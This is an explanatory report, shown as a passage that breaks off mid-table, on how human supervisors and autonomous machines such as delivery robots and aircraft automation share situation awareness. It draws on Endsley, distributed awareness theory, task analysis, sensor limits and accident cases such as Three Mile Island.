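# Shared Situation Awareness Between Human Supervisors and Autonomous Systems

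## What it means for a supervisor and a machine to share awareness

Shared situation awareness is the degree to which team members have the same understanding of what they all need to know. Researchers developed the idea for teams of people and now also apply it to teams in which one member is an autonomous machine, such as a driverless vehicle, an automated plant or software that works through a long task. The supervisor of such a machine has to know what is happening, how the machine's software has interpreted it, and where the two differ.

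The term "situation awareness" comes from aviation. *State-of-Science*, a review of the competing theories by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, found that hardly anyone had used the phrase in print before 1988, when Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors (the study of people at work with machines), published the definition that most people still quote. In *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) counted 2,860 empirical studies in eleven fields. Driving (600) and health care (572) have both overtaken aviation (428). In the studies of autonomous systems, they saw the person's role change from controlling the machine to supervising it or collaborating with it.

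### Supervising without steering

Unlike a driver, who steers moment by moment, a supervisor sets a goal, leaves the machine to pursue it, watches, and steps in when something looks wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control. It covers a pilot with the autopilot engaged, an operator in a power station control room, and someone at a desk overseeing vehicles in another town.

Supervising an autonomous system is harder than it looks, for reasons that the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out in 1983 and Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) restate in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*. The more advanced the control system, the more crucial its human operator's contribution. Designers automate whatever they can, so the operator is left with the tasks they could not automate, often with little support. A supervisor who lacks skill in the work would not know what to look for on the screen and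 could not take over effectively if the machine had to hand the work back.

Writers on automation describe a person's role by its relation to the control loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human *in* the loop is one of the steps in the cycle, so the machine proposes an action and waits for the person to decide. A human *on* the loop watches from outside the cycle and can change the machine's instructions, but the machine senses, decides and acts by itself. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, states that a person on the loop is not expected to catch an error before it occurs, and can only switch the automation off or change how it behaves from then on. This is less control than many people assume, because they expect the person to have a veto in time to prevent harm.

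A supervisor can be in the loop for one vehicle and on the loop for another within the same minute. In a hypothetical example, one supervisor oversees twelve small delivery vehicles in a distant town. Each vehicle has cameras, a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) and a radio link that carries video and status messages to the supervisor and instructions back. The supervisor can change a destination, approve an unusual manoeuvre or order a stop, but cannot steer. When a fallen branch blocks vehicle 3, its software sends a request to mount the kerb. The supervisor is in the loop because the vehicle stays where it is until the answer comes. Meanwhile, vehicle 8 brakes for a dog without waiting for approval. The supervisor is on the loop for this decision, and the braking is over before the dog appears on the screen.

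### Three levels of awareness

Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving the elements of an environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status in the near future. In the invented desk example, vehicle 5's battery illustrates all three.

- **Perception (level 1).** The supervisor sees that vehicle 5 has 18 per cent of its charge left.
- **Comprehension (level 2).** Three deliveries remain, at about 5 per cent each, and the drive back to the depot takes another 8. The vehicle needs 23 per cent and has 18, so it cannot finish its round.
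- **Projection (level 3).** After the last delivery it will have 3 per cent for a drive that takes 8. It will come to a halt less than halfway home, on the ring road, in the evening traffic.

A supervisor could perceive something without comprehending it, or comprehend it without projecting what will happen next. For example, a supervisor who sees the number 18 but has forgotten the remaining stops will not be alarmed. Although the levels are numbered, they need not occur in order. Endsley has repeatedly corrected the reading that perception finishes before comprehension begins, as Stanton and colleagues acknowledge. Projection can direct perception, as when a supervisor who already expects trouble on the ring road checks the battery.

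A supervisor's awareness draws on two kinds of knowledge. A mental model is lasting knowledge of how something works. The supervisor has learnt, for example, that these vehicles use more charge in cold weather and that their software treats any object that stays still for long enough as an obstacle. A situation model is what the supervisor currently takes to be true, for instance that vehicle 5 is low on charge and vehicle 3 is waiting. The supervisor uses the mental model, which changes over months, to interpret what goes into the situation model, which changes by the second.

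When the division of labour becomes flexible, some information moves from the mental model to the situation model. If the machine always does the parking, a person can learn that once as part of their mental model. But if person and machine trade the task back and forth, both have to keep track of who is parking at the moment. The National Academies therefore list goals, current assignments, plans, task status and modes among the things that both sides' situation models have to contain.

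### Team awareness and shared awareness

Endsley defines team situation awareness as the degree to which each team member has the awareness that their job requires. She and a colleague later defined shared situation awareness as the degree to which team members have the same awareness of what more than one of them needs to know.

Team awareness can be high when shared awareness is low, and vice versa. Suppose vehicle 6 is on a wet hill. Its software must register how much the wheels slip, and the supervisor must know that the shop at the top closes at six. If each has the fact it needs, team awareness is complete on both points, and neither fact needs to be shared. Now suppose vehicle 6 is in front of a locked gate. Its software has classified the gate as closed, the supervisor can see that it is closed, and both predict that the vehicle will stay there. Shared awareness is high, but team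 awareness is poor because the supervisor's job is now to supply the gate code, which is in an e-mail the supervisor has not read.

A designer who confuses team awareness with shared awareness will tend to send everybody everything, which makes it hard for a supervisor of twelve vehicles to find the facts that matter. The literature adds to the confusion. In an influential 1995 definition, Eduardo Salas and colleagues called team awareness a "shared understanding". Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) note in *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* that researchers on human-machine teams use the two terms interchangeably, and the three also do so in their own paper.

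Some authors call shared awareness "common ground", a term from the study of conversation for what two speakers can assume they both understand. The National Academies prefer the term "situation awareness", partly because some researchers have found common-ground methods hard to apply and lacking in measures. The committee's scheme for building shared awareness comes from work on human teams and has four parts: requirements, devices, mechanisms and processes. At the invented desk, the requirements would be an agreed list of the facts both sides need. The devices would be the map, the video and the status messages. The mechanisms would be mental models similar enough for both sides to read a status message the same way, and the processes would be routines such as confirming an instruction before acting on it.

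Awareness can be shared under either definition and still be wrong, so sameness and accuracy need separate checks. This distinction matters a good deal when one member of the pair is a machine.

### What a machine has in place of awareness

A delivery vehicle's software keeps records that serve some of the functions that awareness serves in a person, and engineers have ordinary names for these records. This does not require assuming that the vehicle experiences the street.

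The *state estimate* is the software's best calculation of where the vehicle is, how fast it is moving and what condition it is in, usually with a margin of error, such as 41.2 metres along the lane, give or take 0.3. The *world model* is a list of the surrounding objects, each with a type, position, speed and predicted path. The *plan* is the sequence of movements the software has selected, from the next few seconds of steering up to the order of the deliveries. *Confidence* is a number attached to any of these, such as 0.93 for the label "pedestrian". This number deserves some suspicion because the software computes it from the same sensor data that produced the label. It is informative to a supervisor only if about 93 in 100 of the objects given 0.93 turn out to be pedestrians.

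These records roughly match Endsley's levels. Position and speed resemble perception, and predicted paths resemble projection. Comprehension has the weakest counterpart in such a vehicle. The world model may contain "van, stationary" but have no way to represent "the driver has gone in for a signature and will be back in a minute".

The National Academies add that a machine may also need a model of its human partner, including whether the supervisor is busy or already looking at this vehicle, and a model of itself. They call the second "AI self-awareness", meaning only a system's ability to track its own performance and capabilities, with no implication of consciousness. In fog, for example, a vehicle's software could lower its confidence and alert the supervisor early.

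Researchers disagree about whether the word "awareness" should apply to machines. Fang and colleagues attribute situation awareness to both humans and machines. Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Team Cognition*, also report the opposite position, that maintaining awareness is the people's job and autonomous teammates exist to take over tasks so that people can concentrate on it. Their own view is that the human team members must be able to see the machine's relevant records, whatever those records are called.

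Humr and colleagues go further and conclude that intelligent autonomous systems cannot generate shared awareness with people. They argue that such systems lack requisite variety (enough different responses to match the disturbances they must counter), the ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and an algedonic loop (a direct signal of pain or pleasure that works like an alarm). The argument is conceptual and rests on a demanding notion of sharing, in which both parties are rational agents who understand the situation in the same way. Endsley's definition requires less. Somebody can check whether vehicle 3 and its supervisor both register the lane as blocked, and the answer does not depend on whether the vehicle can reason about lanes that might have been clear. The three missing abilities would limit how much a given machine can share, but they do not show that it can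 share nothing.

In research on the safety of language models, "situational awareness" means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including that it is a language model, how its developers trained it, and whether the present conversation is a test or real use. This report is about how closely the supervisor's understanding of the current task matches the machine's. A model could answer every question about its own circumstances correctly while its supervisor doesn't know what it is doing to a company's files, and a delivery vehicle's software can keep an excellent record of the street without containing anything about its own training.

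### Three moments at the invented desk

*The pictures agree and are right.* Vehicle 4 comes up behind a van that blocks its lane. The world model shows a stationary vehicle ahead and a car approaching in the other lane, and the plan is to wait for the car and then pass. The supervisor opens the camera, sees a man unloading boxes, and expects vehicle 4 to do what it has planned, which it does. The two pictures are far from identical, since the software has the width of the gap to within centimetres and the supervisor knows about the boxes. But they match on what is in the way and what happens next, which both sides need.

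A supervisor and a vehicle can have different pictures of the same scene. Suppose vehicle 7 stops behind four cars that its software has classified as a queue at a traffic light, and it plans to wait for them to move. The supervisor notices that the cars are empty and parked, so vehicle 7 will stay there until somebody intervenes. Here the supervisor is right, but the vehicle could as easily be right in another case. Its lidar might detect a chain across an entrance when the chain is too thin to show up on the supervisor's compressed video. A difference between the pictures is a reason to check both, even though it does not establish which is wrong, but the supervisor has to be able to see the difference. The status "waiting" is not enough to reveal it, because that status fits both a queue and a row of parked cars.

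*The pictures agree and are wrong.* Vehicle 9 is driving between tall buildings that reflect the satellite signals, and its position estimate has shifted eight metres sideways. The estimate puts it on a service road, but it is actually in the bus lane of the main road next door. The planning software and the map on the supervisor's screen both use this estimate. The supervisor checks the map, sees vehicle 9 on the service road where it should be, and moves on to the next vehicle. Comparing the two pictures would show no difference. This is a common-source error, in which both sides are wrong because they depend on the same faulty input. If shared awareness only requires the two pictures to match, vehicle 9 and its supervisor share it as fully as vehicle 4 and its supervisor did.

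### Where awareness lies

So far, this report has treated awareness as something an individual has. The supervisor has it, and the machine has records that stand in for it. Researchers have argued for about thirty years over whether this is the right way to divide awareness.

Endsley treats situation awareness as a state of knowledge in an individual's mind that can be compared with the facts. Stanton and colleagues identify three assumptions behind this view: that awareness exists in operators' heads, that the situation has a true state for them to know, and that expert or standard performance shows what good awareness looks like. They accept that these assumptions hold for much work, such as a pilot going through a pre-flight checklist.

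Their case against making it the only view comes from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied landing approaches in an airline cockpit. The aircraft has to slow from 245 knots to 227, then 177, 152 and 128, with a change to the flaps or slats on the wings at each reduction. The right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the crew look them up in a booklet before the descent and slide small pointers, called speed bugs, to the right places around the rim of the airspeed dial. After that they can forget the numbers. If a researcher stopped the flight and asked for the four speeds, the pilots could not give them, which raises the question of whether their awareness is poor.

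In Stanton, Salmon and their colleagues' theory of distributed situation awareness, awareness belongs to the whole system of people and artefacts. In a cockpit, for example, speed bugs mark the speeds on the airspeed indicator, and the pilots know which flap setting goes with which stage of the descent. The aircraft flies safely because these are combined when the needle reaches a bug. The system's awareness depends on transactions, exchanges in which one party passes something on and both end up with a changed picture. The theory also replaces shared awareness as the goal with *compatible* awareness, in which people's views fit together but need not be the same. A pilot who is flying and a pilot who is monitoring interpret the same instruction from air traffic control differently because they have different jobs.

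A defender of Endsley's view can answer that the pilots didn't need to remember the four speeds, only to know whether the needle had reached the next speed bug, and that a well-made list of requirements would have included this. The disagreement over "shared" and "compatible" also shrinks, since Endsley asks for sameness only on the points that both members need. But the two views still lead to different explanations of accidents. In the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, ice blocked all three of the tubes that measured airspeed. False readings reached the cockpit, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew had to fly the aircraft with no clear indication of why. Stanton and colleagues consider it plausible that noise and shaking made the pilot at the controls think the aircraft was going too fast, so he climbed to slow it down. It stalled and fell into the ocean. An investigator who focuses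 on the individual quickly concludes that the pilot lost situation awareness, whereas one who takes the distributed view starts with the tubes and follows the bad information to the crew, which gives engineers more places to intervene.

Treating devices as aware agents departs from ordinary language, since it means calling an airspeed tube aware, and proponents concede that the idea is controversial. Kip Smith and Peter Hancock took one of several intermediate positions in 1995, arguing that awareness arises from the interaction between person and world rather than residing in either. People's knowledge directs where they look, and what they find changes that knowledge.

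The harshest criticism of situation awareness is that the term explains nothing. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) described concepts that sound scientific but behave like folk wisdom. Such concepts replace one label with another without breaking the phenomenon into measurable parts. No observation could refute them, and people stretch them to cases they were never meant for. The paper's worked example is complacency, but both critics and defenders have applied the charge to situation awareness. On this view, the explanation is circular because the pilot's error is the evidence that he had lost awareness, and the loss of awareness is then used to explain the error. Dekker later made the point about an American fighter crew that bombed the wrong village, writing that a loss of awareness is merely the difference between what we know now and what the pilot knew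 then.

Endsley (2015), in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, replied that the criticisms of her model rest on misreadings of it. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, agreed with her about the fallacies and strongly endorsed the concept's usefulness, but insisted on distinguishing awareness from the decisions and actions that follow from it. The charge of circularity depends on that distinction. If a researcher measures awareness before the outcome, by asking operators what is going on and scoring their answers, the score may fail to predict how well they do, so the concept can be refuted. The National Academies cite a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance, though we cannot tell from this figure how often researchers looked for the link and found nothing. Stanton and colleagues add that people sometimes perform well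 with poor awareness and badly with good awareness, which weakens awareness as a predictor but also shows that it is not just another name for performance.

The charge of circularity does apply to accident reports, where the investigator has no earlier measurement, infers the state of mind from the crash, and then cites it as the cause of the crash. The distributed school largely concedes this. Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), introducing a journal issue on the dispute, observed that the school's members accept much of Dekker's argument and use it against the focus on individuals. But attributing the loss to the system instead of the pilot does not remove the circularity. "The system lost awareness" explains no more than "the pilot lost awareness" unless the report identifies the exchange that failed, as the account of flight 447 does.

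The three views lead designers to work differently, as the slipped position estimate of vehicle 9 illustrates. A designer who follows Endsley lists what the supervisor has to know at each level, including which road each vehicle is on and how certain that is, and builds the screen around the list. In trials, the designer asks supervisors where vehicle 9 is and scores their answers against an independent survey of its position, because the vehicle's own log contains the error and would make a wrong answer count as correct. A designer who follows Stanton and Salmon draws a network of who or what holds each piece of information and when it has to pass to somebody else. The network shows that the planning software and the supervisor's map both depend on a single position estimate, so the designer can add a second source, such as a camera that reads street signs, before any vehicle leaves the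 depot. Stanton and colleagues recommend the individual approach where the work is stable and has an accepted right way to do it, and the systemic approach elsewhere.

Dekker and Hollnagel would have the designer study what supervisors do rather than what is in their minds, including which cameras they open, how long they take to respond, and what checks they have invented. They think this kind of improvisation keeps imperfect designs working. They cite a study of operating rooms in which staff had to reconfigure a new patient monitor by hand before every operation, and did it so routinely that they called the result the "normal" screen. A supervisor at the hypothetical desk might likewise open the street camera whenever a vehicle goes in among tall buildings. A designer who had never watched the work could remove the camera button to tidy up the display, without realizing that it was the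 supervisor's only way to check where vehicle 9 really is.

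## Deciding what each side needs to know

Before a designer can help a supervisor and a machine share awareness, someone has to list the facts each needs. The usual method is goal-directed task analysis, which Debra Jones and Mica Endsley describe step by step in their part of Hoffman's *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005).

Jones and Endsley ask what people are trying to achieve. An ordinary task analysis records what people do and in what order, but tasks change with the equipment, while goals mostly do not. A crew navigates very differently in an automated cockpit than in an older one, but in both the crew has to know where the aircraft is and how far it is off course. For the same reason, the analyst writes down what people would ideally like to know, even if no current sensor can supply it.

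### From goals to information

The analyst starts with manuals and job descriptions, mainly to learn the vocabulary, but also needs to interview experts, because they use knowledge that nobody has written down. For example, Hoffman tells of a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting the floors she could see. If she still couldn't see the tenth floor at ten in the morning, pilots would not take off until after lunch.

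Next, the analysts interview one expert at a time, for two hours at most and preferably with two interviewers. They arrange their notes as a tree. The overall goal of the job is at the top, usually with three to six main goals below it, which divide into subgoals. Under each subgoal, the analysts list the decisions it requires, phrased as questions. A yes-or-no question does not usually qualify, because a decision should bring several pieces of information together. In an army example, "How will enemy courses of action affect friendly objectives?" qualifies, but "Does the commander have all the information needed on enemy courses of action?" does not. Finally, under each decision, the analysts list the information needed to make it, at the levels of perception, comprehension and projection.

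The analysts then take one branch at a time back to the experts, since the whole tree tends to overwhelm people, and revise it after each interview. A larger group of experts checks the final version. The analysts also check the tree by watching people at work. If an operator looks up something that is not in the tree, the analysts need to find out why. Jones and Endsley say that 3 to 10 sessions are common. The finished tree has no timeline or order of priority, because people switch between goals as the situation changes.

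The method depends heavily on judgement, and Jones and Endsley admit to "a fair degree of subjectivity". In *Goal Directed Task Analysis*, a post on a forum for human factors specialists, Dulude (2024) reported finding no published details of how analysts turn interview data into a tree. Endsley replied that her team usually drafts the tree from the first interview and its own background knowledge, then uses later interviews to restructure it and fill gaps. The first expert interviewed may therefore have more influence than the rest, who mostly react to a draft.

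### Adding the machine's list

The vehicle's list has to come from its engineers, since a vehicle cannot be interviewed. They can say which inputs the software uses for each decision and which ones it lacks. The format can stay the same. In *Using Goal Directed Task Analysis with Army Brigade Officer Teams*, Bolstad, Riley and colleagues applied the analysis to several brigade officers to establish each one's goals and requirements. A designer can treat the supervisor and the vehicle as two such officers.

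With the two trees side by side, the designer looks for facts that appear in both. Those facts should be shared, and the rest can stay with whichever side needs them. The designer has to compare the facts by meaning, because the same fact may appear as "stationary object, lane 1" in one tree and "parked van" in the other. Some shared facts are easy to miss because they concern the cooperation itself. The National Academies' list includes goals, assignments, plans and status. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, adds the ability to perform a task, that task's effects on other tasks, and projected actions.

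No one has experience supervising a machine that does not exist yet, so for future military drones, Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, drew on 27 experts on today's unmanned vehicles. Six helped to define the core tasks under the headings monitor, detect, assess and decide. Another thirteen rated each task on a five-step scale from fully human to fully autonomous, once for current practice and once for about twenty years ahead. The remaining eight reviewed what information humans and automation would need to exchange during some of the detection tasks.

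Dividing up the work first makes sense, because the division determines what each side needs to know. On the second step of the scale, the software passes on every abnormal reading. On the third, it passes on only some, so the supervisor also needs to know how it selects them. But a list of information needs made this way is only as accurate as the experts' guesses about future automation.

### Working through a blocked street

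In the invented example, one of the desk supervisor's goals is to clear a blocked street, which means getting a vehicle past or around an obstruction. Vehicle 3 has stopped at the fallen branch and sent a request to mount the kerb. The goal involves three decisions: what is in the way and how long it will stay there, which way past it is safest, and how the delay will affect the rest of the round.

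The second decision shows how the levels build on each other. The pavement is 1.9 metres wide, the vehicle is 1.1 metres wide, and a woman with a pushchair is walking towards it from 30 metres away (perception). The remaining 0.8 metres is too narrow for her to pass comfortably, so the vehicle has to be back on the road before she arrives (comprehension). At 1.2 metres per second she will arrive in 25 seconds, and the manoeuvre takes 18 seconds (projection). The supervisor therefore has 7 seconds to approve the request. After that, it is better to wait for her to pass.

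| Decision | Only the supervisor needs | Only the vehicle needs | Both need | Who learns the shared fact first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is in the way, and how long will it stay? | Whom to call to remove it | The exact outline of the branch | The branch blocks the lane, and a crew will take an hour to come | Vehicle (the blockage); supervisor (the hour) |
| Which way past is safest? | The town's rules about driving on pavements | The height of the kerb to the centimetre | When the woman will arrive, and how long the manoeuvre takes | Vehicle |
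| What will the delay do to the round? | Which customers will accept a late parcel | The steering and speed for the new route | The new order of deliveries | Supervisor |

The last column shows the designer who has to inform whom and where delay matters. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) points out that remote operators see a vehicle's actions late and that the vehicle responds late to their input. If the invented radio link takes half a second each way, the supervisor has 6 seconds to decide instead of 7.

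### Checking the list against four situation models

According to the National Academies, people and AI systems both need up-to-date models of the surrounding world, the task, their teammate and themselves. The designer can look for gaps in the list by checking what it includes for each of these eight models, four per side.

The table covers the environment well and the task reasonably well, although it omits whether vehicle 3 will stay put if it gets no answer. It doesn't cover teammates. Vehicle 3 needs to know whether the supervisor is free, since a request with a 7-second limit is pointless if the supervisor is busy with vehicle 8. The supervisor needs to know whether vehicle 3 has registered that the approval expires.

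The boxes for what each side knows about itself are also empty. Vehicle 3 should have a record of the highest kerb it can climb and of any mud on its cameras. The supervisor should be aware of being tired or overloaded, which the committee says could prompt team members to shift tasks between them. The check identifies omissions but doesn't show whether filling them would help. The committee considers it an open question whether a machine coordinates better with people when it has a model of its teammate or of its own limits.

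### How much to share

A thorough analysis of what a supervisor needs to know lists more information than anyone can monitor. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, Wolf and Diermeyer (2025) reviewed more than 60 interfaces for remote operation and in-vehicle use and found 57 kinds of information on them. At 57 items per vehicle, the hypothetical supervisor of twelve vehicles would have 684 to monitor. An earlier interview study they cite reduced 80 requirements for remote driving to 20 essential ones, but that would still mean 240 for twelve vehicles.

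The list therefore needs to change with the situation as well as be shorter. Wolf and Diermeyer asked nine experts to rate each item as irrelevant, nice to have or necessary at five stages, from self-driving through remote operation and back again. They then designed one display that stays the same throughout and another that shows fewer items while the vehicle drives itself. The experts rated only what should be on the screen permanently, so an item they rated irrelevant could still deserve a warning when something goes wrong with it. The National Academies suggest filters that let one team member call up information relevant to another's role and then hide it again.

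*A situation awareness analysis scheme to identify deficiencies of complex man-machine interactions* (Van Doorn, Rusak and Horvath) draws the same distinction in theory. It treats required awareness as a subset of a person's information needs that depends on how goals, tasks, the system and the individual interact. *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticizes existing models for not showing how requirements change with context, including which facts people and vehicles should share and which each should hold alone.

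Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, tried to fill this gap by interviewing 16 people who had worked repeatedly with robots in settings such as mock disaster sites, orchards, mines and aircraft manufacturing. Their framework tracks over time how much awareness the job requires and how much the person has. They draw the required awareness as a band because learning something slightly early or late does no harm.

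A supervisor's awareness can differ from what the job requires in five ways. A supervisor with *excess* awareness knows more than necessary, which may do no immediate damage but is tiring and leaves less capacity for other work. *Incomplete* awareness leaves people unable to explain what a robot is doing, and *inaccurate* awareness leads them to intervene when they shouldn't. *Latency* is the delay between a robot needing help and the person realizing it. *Loss* means the person never realizes it. If the invented supervisor takes ten seconds to notice vehicle 3's request, that delay is latency, and by then the pushchair has made the original answer wrong.

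Of the 16 participants, 15 said the awareness they needed depended on the robot's capability for autonomy, and 14 said it depended on how difficult or critical the task was. They needed more awareness in unfamiliar or changing surroundings and less when the robot was reliable. Eight mentioned the number of robots, and some of them added that a person with many robots should aim for a high-level picture of the mission rather than details of each robot.

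More autonomy did not always reduce how much people had to keep track of. Two participants who had worked with a robot that could change its own level of autonomy sometimes had more to track, because they had to notice each switch and judge whether it was right.

All 16 agreed that the required level varies, but this is weak evidence because the interviews included fluctuation as a set topic. Fourteen of them worked in robotics research or engineering, and the study did not measure whether anyone performed better with the amount of information they said they needed. The framework gives designers sensible directions (show more in difficult streets, less for a reliable vehicle) but no quantities. Adjusting how much the supervisor sees based on a vehicle's own reports would also be risky. Vehicle 9, with its slipped position estimate, would report an easy road and normal operation, so the display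 would show less about it than about any other vehicle, even though it was in the most trouble.

### What requirements lists leave out

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into six categories with 21 subcategories. When the researchers tried the scheme on 448 requirements from 19 other sources, all of them fitted one of the six categories, and 412 also fitted a subcategory.

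| Category | Typical content | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and awareness | Status, data, changes of mode | 56 | 70 |
| Control and coordination | Who does what, and who can change it | 59 | 62 |
| Communication and decision support | Advice, explanations, interface design | 100 | 131 |
| Safety and risk mitigation | Safe modes, recovery, workspace design | 61 | 60 |
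| Team performance monitoring | Checks on how people or robots are doing | 9 | 21 |
| Team capabilities and authority | What each side must be able to do | 76 | 104 |
| **Total** | | **361** | **448** |

These figures count statements in documents and do not measure importance. One field can also dominate a subcategory. Industrial manufacturing, for example, supplied 39 of the second set's 40 requirements on the physical surroundings. Still, the two sets have some of the same gaps. Of the first set's 56 requirements on information sharing, 51 concern what the robot makes available to people, and only 5 concern what it should receive from them or know about them. In the second set the split is 56 to 14. The five specialists who reviewed the scheme also noticed that it contained little about what a robot should know about its human partner.

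Lists of this kind often contain raw data where the supervisor needs its meaning, partly because experts tend to answer in terms of readings. Jones and Endsley recommend asking why a pilot needs the altitude, which reveals that the pilot wants to know how far the aircraft is from its assigned height and from the ground. For the invented desk, the analyst should get from "battery: 18 per cent" to "cannot finish its round". An answer can also be too general. If an officer asks for "enemy strengths", the analyst has to find out which facts go into that assessment.

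Projection is easy to miss because experts make predictions without saying so. Jones and Endsley advise interviewers to listen for the difference between questions about the present, such as "where is everyone at?", and questions about the future, such as "where will the enemy strike next?". Mavridou and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own scheme, which covers predictions that a team member's performance will decline but does not fully cover predictions that control is about to pass from one side to the other. The hypothetical supervisor would want to know that vehicle 3 will need a decision in two minutes, early enough to finish with vehicle 8 first.

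The rarest type of requirement is that a decision aid tell its user when it cannot help, either because it lacks data or because the problem is beyond its abilities. Only 3 of the 361 requirements in the first set, and none of the 448 in the second, are of this type. Mavridou and colleagues regard this as a real gap in specifications, along with the small number of requirements in the second set on recovering from failure (1) and on overriding or shutting down the robot (4). The count slightly exaggerates the gap, because some requirements under system status cover failures, declining performance and the uncertainty of predictions.

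But a machine can reach its limits without any fault to report. When vehicle 7 waited behind the parked cars, its sensors and software were working as designed, and every status message could have been correct. The supervisor's list was missing the fact that these vehicles cannot tell whether a stationary car has anyone in it.

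## Checking what the sensors can register

A fact on the requirements list is useful to the supervisor only if a sensor can register it and the information reaches the supervisor's screen. Every step between sensor and screen loses some information, and the screen rarely shows what is missing.

### From the street to the screen

Suppose a cyclist is riding towards vehicle 2 of the invented fleet at 6 metres per second. The vehicle can detect her only if a sensor covers the place where she is, and coverage is patchy even on an expensive vehicle. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the sensors on a car that Uber was testing in Arizona. The lidar reached a little over 100 metres in every direction. Each radar alternated between a beam 20 degrees wide that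 reached 180 metres and a beam 90 degrees wide that reached 65 metres. The car also had eleven cameras, and ultrasonic sensors with a range of 5 metres. If a van is parked on the corner, vehicle 2's cameras and lidar will not register the cyclist until she has passed it.

Resolution limits what a sensor can distinguish within the area it covers. If vehicle 2's camera spreads 1,920 pixels over 90 degrees, a cyclist half a metre wide appears about 15 pixels wide at a distance of 40 metres. The radio link sends the supervisor a smaller picture, 640 pixels wide, in which the cyclist is only about 5 pixels wide. The software might recognize a person when the supervisor can see only a blur.

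Sampling and delay make the information old. At ten images per second, the cyclist moves 0.6 metres between images. The video takes half a second to reach the desk, during which she moves another 3 metres. If the vehicle sends a status message every two seconds, the latest one can be two and a half seconds old, and the cyclist may be 15 metres closer than when the software reported a clear path.

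The detection software then gives each possible object a score and adds it to the world model only if the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.50, a possible cyclist that scores 0.48 is left out, and later stages of the system receive the same world model as they would for an empty road.

Fusion combines the readings of several sensors into one estimate, which can hide a disagreement between them. Suppose the satellite receiver places vehicle 11 eight metres to the left of where the wheel sensors place it, and each has a margin of error (a standard deviation) of 1 metre. The standard formula weights each reading by one over its squared margin. The weights here are equal, so the estimate is 4 metres from each reading, with a margin of 1/√2, or about 0.7 metres. This margin is tighter than either sensor's because the formula doesn't account for how far apart the readings are. A careful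 designer therefore has the software check the gap before combining them. If both margins were right, the difference between the readings would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 metres. A gap of 8 metres is more than five times that, so the software should report a fault instead of averaging.

The supervisor's map reduces all of this to a dot, which shows no margin of error, age or history of disagreement unless the display's designer includes them.

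### Whether the readings could reveal the fact

Engineers call a fact *observable* if someone who knows how the system behaves could work it out from the available readings, even if no sensor measures it directly. For example, an engineer can calculate a vehicle's speed from two positions recorded one second apart. Worn brakes are unobservable while a vehicle cruises, because its readings are the same as those of a vehicle with good brakes. They become observable when the vehicle brakes.

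A practical test is to compare two situations that differ in the fact that matters and look for a reading that would also differ. When vehicle 7 waited behind the parked cars, the video distinguished them from a real queue, but the status message did not. The result therefore depends on which readings reach the person who needs them.

An indicator light at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania failed this test on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened when pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light in the control room showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve. The light would have looked the same whether the valve was shut or stuck open. The operators took it to mean that the valve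 had closed. The light was added in response to an incident a year earlier in which the valve had stuck open.

Other readings could have revealed the leak, and the commission faulted the operators for not heeding them. The water level in the pressurizer, the tank below the valve, was rising while the pressure fell, a combination an engineer at another utility had analysed more than a year before. But the control room made the leak hard to infer. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Several instruments went off scale, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and then jammed. The operators believed the system was filling up, so they cut the emergency water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The commission concluded that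 if the operators had left the flow alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

A supervisor needs to know the state of the equipment, and a record of the command sent to it is a poor substitute. At the hypothetical desk, "stop sent" should look different from "wheels stationary", and "wheels stationary" should come from a sensor on the wheels.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

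A hazard that the sensors can register may still fail to trigger an alert. Signal detection theory distinguishes four outcomes: a hit (an alert during a hazard), a miss (no alert during a hazard), a false alarm (an alert when there is no hazard), and a correct rejection (no alert when there is no hazard). The *hit rate* is the share of hazards that produce an alert. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of hazard-free moments that produce an alert. It is easily confused with the share of alerts that are false.

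Suppose a supervisor monitors 12 vehicles for an eight-hour shift, a total of 5,760 vehicle-minutes. If 1 minute in 1,000 contains a hazard, the shift contains 5.76 hazards. With a hit rate of 95 per cent, the software detects about 5.5 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, it also raises about 115 false alarms in the other 5,754 minutes. The supervisor therefore gets about 120 alerts, or one every four minutes, and about 1 in 22 is real.

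If one minute in 1,000 contains a hazard, a detector that catches 95 per cent of hazards and gives a false alert in 2 per cent of the other minutes will produce about 20 false alerts for every hazard. Most people given only the two percentages expect most of the alerts to be real, because they overlook the base rate, which is how common hazards are.

The designer can set the detector's threshold anywhere on the scale of scores. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses. The table uses the textbook assumption that the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for minutes with a hazard and one for minutes without. Under this assumption, a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent mean that the centres of the curves are 3.7 standard deviations apart.

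| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False alerts per shift | Share of alerts that are real | Missed hazards |
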